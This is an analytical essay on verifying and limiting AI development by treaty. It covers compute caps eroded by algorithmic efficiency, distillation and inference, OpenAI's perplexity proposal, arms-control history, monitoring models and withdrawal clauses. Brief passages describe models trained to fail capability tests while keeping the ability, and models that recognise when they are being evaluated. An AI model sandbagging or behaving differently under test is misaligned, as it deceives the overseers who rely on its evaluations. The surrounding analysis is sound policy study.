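A cap of 10^26 FLOP that barely rules out some capability at signing will therefore permit it soon afterwards. The table shows what training for the capability would require three years after signing. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to finish that training in 100 days, assuming each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that.

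| Yearly gain in efficiency, g | Operations needed after three years | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 1,070 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 134 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | about 7 |

With a threefold yearly gain, the capability still needs a data centre of some size, while with a sixteenfold gain it would need only a single server. The single-server figure is an extrapolation that may well fail, because a technique that saves computation at one scale may not work at another, and the server's few chips would also need enough memory to hold the model. Even so, estimates of the yearly gain g vary enough to imply quite different agreements.

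Setting the cap below the dangerous level gives only temporary protection. If the capability needs 10^26 operations today and the parties set the cap at 10^25, the margin lasts log(10)/log(g) years, where g is the factor by which the required operations fall each year. That is about two years and one month if g is 3, fifteen months if g is 6, and ten months if g is 16. Lowering the cap by another factor of ten adds only the same period again.

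### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much computation was needed to reach a given score at predicting standard test texts. That amount halved about every eight months, which gives a g of 2.8. Their uncertainty range of five to fourteen months gives a g from 5.3 down to 1.8.

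In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6 by combining models' scores on many tests of ability into a single scale. An analysis that month by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to restrict AI training, gave about 16 on one set of scores and more on another.

Part of the gap arises because the studies measure capability differently. A model's accuracy at predicting text reflects how well it learned from the first and longest phase of training. Its score on a mathematics or programming test also reflects what developers do afterwards, including training it to reason through a problem before answering. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from this later work, so a study based on text prediction up to 2023 will miss it. But test scores can exaggerate progress if developers tune small models to do well on familiar tests.

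The MIRI analysis examined how much less computation later developers needed to match a capability others had already reached. Latecomers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so they improve faster than the leaders. A measure of progress at the frontier leaves out most of this advantage.

Efficiency may also improve at different rates for small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and found that they accounted for surprisingly little of the gain Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the gain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If later gains also depend on scale, small developers below a cap will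 progress more slowly than the formula implies.

Catching up matters most for a treaty, because a cap stops giving protection once anyone can reach the dangerous capability while staying under it, by whatever means. The MIRI figure probably overstates the rate under a worldwide cap, because developers would have no new models above the cap to learn from. But relying on a figure as low as 3 would be unwise, because it leaves out most of what developers have learned since 2023.

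The rate could also change after signing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could begin to produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, the first phase of training, as soon as 2027. He bases this on his company's recent experience in mathematics, where one improved model suddenly began to solve long-standing problems. He acknowledges that deep learning research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A cap would limit the largest experiments, but it would also make every researcher who wants a better model work on efficiency.

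### What else escapes a count of training operations

A developer can improve a model's answers without further training by letting it use more computation on each question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. This computation is called inference, and it does not count toward a training threshold. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that extra inference could make up for roughly a tenfold reduction in training computation on some tasks. Inference costs money each time the model is used, so this method suits those who need a few very good answers better than those who serve millions of users.

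Laws differ in how they count further training of an existing model. California's definition adds the computation used in later rounds of training to the original total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. But a small amount of further training can greatly improve a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training a base model that had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on several tests. Even with the further training included, R1 seems to have remained below the European threshold.

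Developers can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, or one four-millionth of 10^26. The resulting model outperformed an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics, and did better still when the researchers made it reason for longer. All three ways around the limit contributed, since the team started from an existing model, copied a stronger one and added computation at inference.

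The experiment is a limited warning because its base model already contained most of the necessary knowledge, and mathematics problems have answers that are easy to check. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy. If every state observed a cap, the best models available to copy would be those that existed when the cap began, and developers could make only limited gains from them. The danger is greater if one state stays outside the agreement and sells access to more powerful models, or if a party secretly trains one.

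A drafter could count some of these things. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered certain distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. The s1 model cost far less. A limit low enough to cover it would also apply to thousands of university projects, and inspectors would have very little to look for.

### Limiting capability directly

If computation is a poor proxy for capability, states might instead agree not to build systems that can do certain things, such as plan a biological attack or carry out AI research unaided. Such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, and it would cover distillation and longer reasoning as well as training.

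However, it would be harder to apply. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it, but may learn that a model has a forbidden ability only after the model exists. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, and tests go out of date. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 largely saturated the tests in use at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, leaving little room for higher scores. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which would make their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide.

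Developers now compete for high test scores, but under a treaty that limited capabilities, a government that wanted to keep developing past the limit would want its models to score low. It could train a model to fail the official test while keeping the tested ability for its own use.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed a measure that falls between computation and practical ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next were p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is

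−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki reports these results for OpenAI's models on its main test set, which is drawn from the company's own code:

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
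| about 0.76 | A model that began to produce major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | The next window, where he expects further transformative abilities |

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want perplexity used alongside other evaluations, and the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They gave no number. They also did not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal is for a standard among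 companies, but states could use the same measure in an agreement.

Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach a score of 0.70 with a tenth of the computation, the score is still 0.70, so a limit on perplexity would not erode as L/g^t describes. A researcher who posts as Tenobrus and works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment, while doubting that perplexity was exactly the right measure. The blogger thezvi (2026) quoted the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, also welcomed perplexity as a natural basis for limits. Developers can also track the score during training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

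But the score leaves out the gains from reasoning. Pachocki concedes that a model can do much more when it writes out a chain of reasoning, even though this doesn't reduce its perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's own figures give GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 similar scores, although they are nearly three years apart, and most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later phases of training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

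Some of that apparent standstill may come from how the scores are measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for this. If the total prediction error on a passage is 900, a system that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has an error of 0.90 per token, while a system that predicts equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens has an error of 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's graph reflects the measurement more than the models, and OpenAI admits that it had little text available for the test.

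Comparing laboratories is harder still. Each trains on different data and tests on different text, and outsiders cannot check scores that come from OpenAI's private code. A shared test would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on it, and rivals would have to trust whoever kept it. A developer could also look weaker than it was by leaving most computer code out of pretraining and adding it in a later phase that the measurement missed. Training data can also lower scores without any intent to mislead. Pachocki says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general ability would suggest because of what OpenAI trained them on.

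Nobody knows where on the scale the danger lies, either. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores, and he does not know what the next window will bring. The scale also has an unknown floor, because even a perfect model cannot predict some of any text. If the floor were 0.60, a move from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the avoidable error, although it looks smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Near the floor, a measurement error of one or two hundredths could hide a large gain in ability, and two governments measuring honestly could disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line.

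## Whether cheating is found in time to answer it

A limit on the right quantity still fails if a party can break it and get what it wanted before the others react. An American assessment of START from 1989, which Gan (2026) cites in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguished collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and taking countermeasures in time. Suppose these steps take D, J and ℓ months. Verification protects an agreement only if

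D + J + ℓ < w,

where w is the response window, the time between the start of a breakout (a breach, usually secret, meant to gain a decisive lead) and the moment when an answer comes too late.

The United States discovered the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in ample time to respond. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and Krasnoyarsk is deep in Siberia. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, before it was finished. A single radar was also only a small part of a national missile defence, so the United States could safely complain for six years. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Perkovich's *No Losers* lists it as a breach that Moscow later corrected.

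### What inspectors also see

Inspections can shorten D, but they reveal more than compliance. An inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are and how well their owner protects them. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason most rivals never limit their weapons. Like war in Fearon's account, arming leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. But an agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough about a state's arming to reassure its rival without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security.

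One side needs inspectors to see enough that it can be confident of catching a violation, and the other will let them see only so much before inspections make it too vulnerable. They can agree only if the minimum the first side needs is no more than the maximum the second will allow. Otherwise both will arm, even if each would prefer a treaty that the other could be trusted to keep. In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one side can arm, but their online appendix shows that the main results hold when both can.

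The openness that might have shown that Iraq had disarmed after the 1991 Gulf War, for example, would also have helped its enemies. United Nations inspectors had to establish that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It had largely done so, but it still obstructed the inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the US government had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The month before those reports, the United States and Britain had bombed some of the services' buildings.

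*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) recounts that Soviet leaders long objected to intrusive inspections because they suspected them of being a way to gather information. That changed in 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev declared that verification would no longer be an obstacle. The United States had been demanding inspections anywhere and at any time, but it dropped the demand after Moscow began to accept them in 1987, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors in their own laboratories and weapons plants.

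AI is likely to be a hard case. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreement on technologies with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish the two uses and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both problems, because the same chips can train a forbidden model, answer a bank's customers or analyse photographs for an intelligence agency.

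### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. No earlier nuclear treaty had such detailed verification. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and visited declared bases at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. The United States also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviet Union kept inspectors at one in Magna, Utah.

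The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended after thirteen years, on 31 May 2001. From then on, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to detect new missiles.

According to American intelligence, Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range, if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia allegedly flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then shorter distances from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of prohibited range.

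| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2008 | Russia begins flight tests, by the American account |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia in private |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| Early 2017 | American officials say that Russia has deployed the missile |
| December 2018 | NATO's foreign ministers declare Russia in breach |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
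| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Russia denied breaking the treaty and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launcher and container to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away, since seeing a parked missile doesn't show how far it can fly. Russia also accused the United States of basing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from the same type of launcher on land, which made the Russian complaint look more reasonable. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but the two governments used it only a handful of times (Budlong 2021, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*).

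American intelligence found the missile, but judging and answering the breach took another six years. Part of the delay came from the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, this time on the accuser's side. The United States could not publish its evidence without showing Russia how it had obtained it, and some allies took years to convince. Longer inspections would probably have been of limited help, because inspectors could visit only declared sites and Russia made the 9M729 at a different plant from the one they had watched. A right to examine a disputed missile would have been more useful.

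The delay did little harm because the 9M729 missile did not give Russia a decisive lead. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, American verification and the ability to respond in time helped deny Russia a clear military advantage from its violations. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the balance of forces had moved against it since 1987, and faster detection would not have removed that motive.

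### Do inspected treaties last longer?

Researchers disagree about how verification relates to how long agreements last, and they have had few cases to study. In a master's thesis, Budlong compared 29 arms control agreements that had entered into force, 17 of them without verification, and classed those that lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. Budlong found that a lack of verification was associated with longer life, but does not claim that one causes the other, and suggests that there may be an ideal amount of verification between too little and too much.

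The link looks weak even in Budlong's own sample. Seven of the eight agreements with verification, a nuclear-armed member and a body for settling disputes count as long, as do six of the nine with a nuclear-armed member but neither of the other two features. The exceptions in both groups were too recent to have passed 24 years. The thesis also counts a replaced agreement as still in force, so SALT I, which was meant to last five years, counts as long.

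This pattern could appear even if verification always helped, because governments insist on inspections where cheating is most tempting. The agreements without verification include the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries voluntarily coordinate their controls on nuclear goods. Both had lasted more than 45 years when Budlong wrote, but countries that want such controls anyway have little reason to cheat or leave. Budlong also quotes the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who says that states worried about their own compliance often weaken the monitoring or the commitments. Agreements with weak verification would then tend to contain shallow commitments, which Downs and colleagues expect states to keep.

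Budlong cites a dissertation by Andrew Reddie that found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most stringent inspections. This could be because very intrusive inspections provoke disputes, or because negotiators reserve them for the hardest cases.

Nelson's dissertation suggests the opposite of Budlong's. It scores 35 agreements from 0 to 7, with points for breadth, verification, data exchange, review conferences and similar measures. States were less likely to withdraw from agreements that scored 4 or more. However, only three agreements scored above 5. The top-scoring one, from a conference in Stockholm, mainly required governments to give notice of military movements, and few governments would leave a treaty to avoid doing that. Nelson also says that 24 of the 35 agreements were still in force, too many to conclude much about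 how long agreements last.

Later events have weakened Nelson's case. Nelson's dissertation attributes the durability of the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe to intrusive inspections and exchanges of information, but Russia left that treaty in 2023. The United States and Russia have also both left the Open Skies Treaty, even though its purpose was transparency. A better test would compare agreements that were equally tempting to break but were inspected differently, and hardly any such pairs exist.

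### Ways to check a limit on AI

To verify a compute threshold, inspectors would have to confirm that declared computers are used as their owners say and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways to do this even if a well-resourced government tries to cheat. They would focus more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites.

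| Mechanism | How it would work | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Governments report their AI chips, and inspectors check the reports | A reliable count of chips already sold, and protection against smuggling |
| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave | Permission to enter; a count also doesn't show what the chips are computing |
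| Training records | Operators log what their chips do, and inspectors re-run part of the work | A data centre that both sides trust with secret code and data |
| Devices on chips | A chip reports its location, or a secure processor beside it checks its work | Proven protection against tampering by a government |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees report or answer questions about violations | Protection from governments that punish disclosure |

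Physical inspection could start at once, but most technical methods still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart wrote. A location device, for example, would answer signals from several servers, and the delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip was from that server. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and add it to existing chips.

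Records have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. Under the earlier assumptions, 29,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. If inspectors verify 95 percent of that time, the remaining 5 percent is enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations. That may be harmless when the agreement begins, but if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, within three years the operator could use the unverified time to train a model with a capability that took 10^26 operations at signing.

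AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for data centres that inspectors can enter. But armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI on classified computers, and their governments would be reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on tracking chips and verifying their use. It says the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that advances in AI could weaken it.

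Some of this work could begin before a treaty exists. The think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

### How much monitoring is enough

None of these mechanisms would catch every violation, but they may not need to. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. As in the repeated game described earlier, T, C and R are the payoffs from cheating, mutual compliance and an open race. In this model, however, the injured country can respond to a breach only if it discovers it within the response window of w months.

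Suppose that monitoring detects a breach at an average rate of m per month. The chance of detecting it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat gets R if caught and T if not, so a country will comply when

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T.

Rearranging gives the amount of monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

Gan sets C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, which makes the logarithm 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319 a month. At that minimum, the chance of catching a breach in time is about 32 percent. This is enough to deter cheating because a cheat who is caught loses 1.5 compared with complying, while one who escapes gains 0.7.

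Governments may want more protection than this, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting its chances to 10 percent would take about 0.19 detections a month (ln(10)/12), which is six times as much monitoring.

Each country must also gain at least as much from the agreement as it loses to monitoring. An agreement gives each country C − R, or 1.5, more than a race does. Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

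### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries' models stop improving, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts to cheat two years into the pause has 16 times as much computing power as at the start and can do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74, because it also learns from the leader's methods, which accounts for 81 percent of its progress at the start and does not depend on its own chips.

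| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Monitoring needed, m | Value of complying after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The agreement is worth keeping as long as the figure in the last column is above 1.0, the value of a race. That figure falls below 1.0 after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

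A year into the pause, neither country has built a better model, so the gap between their models is the same as on the first day, but the follower now needs only 8.61 months to catch up. A fixed standard for detection can therefore become inadequate without anyone noticing. Finding a breach within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

The date depends heavily on the terms and on what monitoring costs.

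| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
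| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

If monitoring costs half as much, month 31.8 is when the model stops applying, not when deterrence fails. The pause is due to end at month 36, and after month 31.8 too little time remains for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a window of 13.79 months, but only 12 are available on the first day.

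Every month spent restarting development shortens the agreement by about four months, and time spent arguing over the evidence would do the same. The dispute over the 9M729 missile lasted six years. Slower growth in the number of chips would help, because extra chips speed up a secret programme. A cap on training runs does not slow that growth, since companies can keep buying chips to serve their customers.

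A follower with as much computing power as the leader could erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. Nearly equal parties therefore need much more monitoring, although they may find it easier to agree on a fair division.

### What the dates depend on

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint that calls its calibration illustrative and warns that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The results are sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If cheating were worth 3.5 instead of 3.2, the agreement would need a window of about 9.2 months and would hold only until about month 10. Gan also assumes that, throughout the pause, the leader's own breakout would take 12 months to become decisive. But the leader's stock of chips grows too, and if that window also shrinks, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

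The model has no false alarms and counts only the resources used for monitoring. Gan acknowledges that it leaves out the harm transparency can do to security. If inspections exposed secrets that each government valued at 0.3, the highest detection rate either would accept would fall from 0.0556 to 0.0444 detections a month, and the agreement would end at about month 12.

Overtaking a paused leader may also not be decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if a government could use it to disable its rival's programme.

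Deterrence also requires that a country that discovers a breach would actually resume development. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances is worth only 0.6. The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario from which Gan takes the rest of the calibration implies about 80 percent. At that level the leader would rather stay paused than race, so the follower could cheat without fearing a response, however good the monitoring was. The fear of a race that makes governments more willing to accept a limit can therefore also make them less willing to enforce it. Safety research during the pause eventually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat to resume development becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

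## Fixed terms and the right to leave

If an agreement will protect its parties for only a few years, they can give it a fixed term, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it, or a withdrawal clause, which lets a single party leave after giving notice. Both make an agreement easier to sign, but they can also end one that is still useful.

### Why lasting agreements take longer to reach

Governments that expect to deal with each other for many years have more to lose by cheating, but also more reason to argue over the terms, because they will have to live with them for longer. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) combines both effects in one model. In the first phase, each side holds out for the treaty it prefers and is worse off for every year without one. Once one side gives in, the two sides move to the repeated game described earlier, in which either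 could gain by cheating until the other notices.

Suppose that a treaty would produce benefits worth 1 a year, and that one side would get either x or y of them, where x is larger. Each side discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so a low r means patience. Going without a treaty costs the sides c₁ and c₂ a year. If neither gives in at once, they can expect to wait

(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

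years for an agreement. With x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and costs of 0.1 each, this comes to 0.2/r.

After signing, a side that receives z a year will comply as long as r times the time it takes to detect cheating is at most ln[(a + c)/(a − z)], where a is its yearly payoff while it cheats unnoticed. If a is 1.2, this limit is about 0.49 for the side with the smaller share, 0.4.

| Yearly discount rate, r | Expected wait for an agreement | Longest detection delay at which both sides comply |
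|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 4.9 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 9.7 years |
| 2% | 10 years | 24 years |

Patient governments can keep an agreement that is hard to monitor, but they take much longer to reach one because better terms are worth more to them and another year's delay matters less.

Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but expected to get better terms by waiting. A government that leads in AI and expects to stay ahead could reason the same way.

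The evidence is suggestive at best. Fearon could not measure governments' patience, so he used the expected length of an agreement as a rough substitute. Disputes over borders and constitutions do take a long time to settle, while central banks agree quickly on joint interventions in currency markets. But borders and constitutions also matter more, which would slow the bargaining however patient the parties were.

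Parties have less reason to fight over what a treaty says if it lasts only for a fixed term. At a discount rate of 5 percent, getting 0.6 a year instead of 0.4 is worth an extra 4 in total under a permanent treaty, but only about 0.9 under a five-year one. The gap between the two treaties is smaller if the parties expect the first treaty to be the starting point for the next.

### Signing for a few years in order to learn

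States may also limit a treaty's term because they don't yet know who will gain from it. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled this as a problem of learning:

1. The parties sign terms that seem acceptable, although they are uncertain how the agreement will divide its gains.
2. They observe the results for some years and learn what the division really is.
3. If the agreement were permanent, a party that turned out to do badly would be stuck with it. Fearing this, it might refuse to sign.
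4. The parties therefore limit the term and plan to renegotiate once they know more. The greater their uncertainty at the start, the more useful this is.

The results also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise. The more noise there is, the less the parties learn by waiting, and the less a planned renegotiation is worth. A standard statistical formula gives an idea of how much less they learn. After n years, observation removes a share n/(n + s²) of the variance of the initial uncertainty, where s is the standard deviation of the yearly noise divided by that of the initial uncertainty. Five years of observation removes 83 percent of the variance if the two standard deviations are equal, but only 24 percent if the noise's is four times as large.

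Koremenos uses the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 as an example of what a limited term can achieve. The agreement set quotas for exporting countries to raise and steady the price of coffee, and importing countries helped enforce them. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Both groups could accept the 1962 quotas because they were temporary. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The United States joined mainly to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused an indefinite commitment.

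The quotas collapsed in July 1989 because the members could not agree on how to divide them, and the price of coffee then fell sharply. She considers the end of the quotas a success because they were no longer needed, which is too generous. But cooperation had survived large changes in who grew the coffee, although the members suspended the quotas for much of the 1970s. It continued through a series of agreements, each lasting only a few years.

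In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) also tested how states choose the length of their agreements. She predicted that they would use fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less often when fixed terms are burdensome. A random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security supported the predictions. Her sample now contains 234 agreements. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that over 80 percent of the economic agreements have a fixed term, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

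One group of researchers judged how uncertain the conditions behind each agreement were, and another recorded its terms, so knowing the terms could not influence the judgements. The results are good evidence that states choose fixed terms when they find the future hard to predict, but not that fixed terms make cooperation last longer. Testing that would require comparing similar agreements with and without fixed terms.

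The two models also imply different schedules for renegotiation. If the parties only need to learn how an agreement works, one renegotiation may be enough. In the 2005 model, uncertainty comes from outside events, such as changes in supply and demand, which continue after the first few years. AI seems closer to coffee, since new algorithms and new competitors will keep changing how much each party gives up under a limit.

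### Leaving because of "extraordinary events"

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but under Article XV a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The party had to say what the events were, though no court or commission could overrule its judgement.

When the United States gave notice in 2001, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake but could do nothing to stop it. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had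 never entered into force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, combined an exit clause with a fixed term. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted it to be permanent. Italy, West Germany and others did not want to commit permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and civil nuclear industries. They compromised on a 25-year term, after which a conference would extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further periods. Koremenos uses the NPT as her main case study and finds that the parties faced the kind of uncertainty in her 2001 model.

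In 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. Learning was probably only part of the reason, since the United States lobbied hard and the nuclear powers promised progress on disarmament and a ban on nuclear tests. Many governments believe that the nuclear powers have not kept those promises. But the weaker parties gave up some leverage when they agreed to the extension, because they can no longer threaten to withhold renewal.

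North Korea is the only state to have announced that it was leaving the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only the one remaining day had to pass. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor the treaty. Many governments reject this reasoning, and the United States still treats North Korea as a member in violation. (Finke gives the treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X says three.)

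The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members and has had one exit, North Korea's, which is disputed. This suggests that a withdrawal clause does not by itself cause many withdrawals. But the clause does not protect well against a determined state. North Korea built up much of its nuclear industry while it was a member and tested its first bomb in 2006. A state that planned to leave an AI agreement could likewise build data centres lawfully before giving notice.

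Negotiators include such clauses partly because a party usually may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause, which would put off hesitant governments. An exit clause may also discourage secret cheating by letting states leave openly. Open exit is safer for the other parties because it warns them, but it is less attractive to a state that expects to escape detection. A state that leaves openly can expect the contest payoff, R, while one that cheats in secret gets the larger payoff, T, until it is discovered. Russia could have left the INF Treaty at six months' notice, but according to the United States it spent years secretly developing a banned missile instead.

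### How New START ran out

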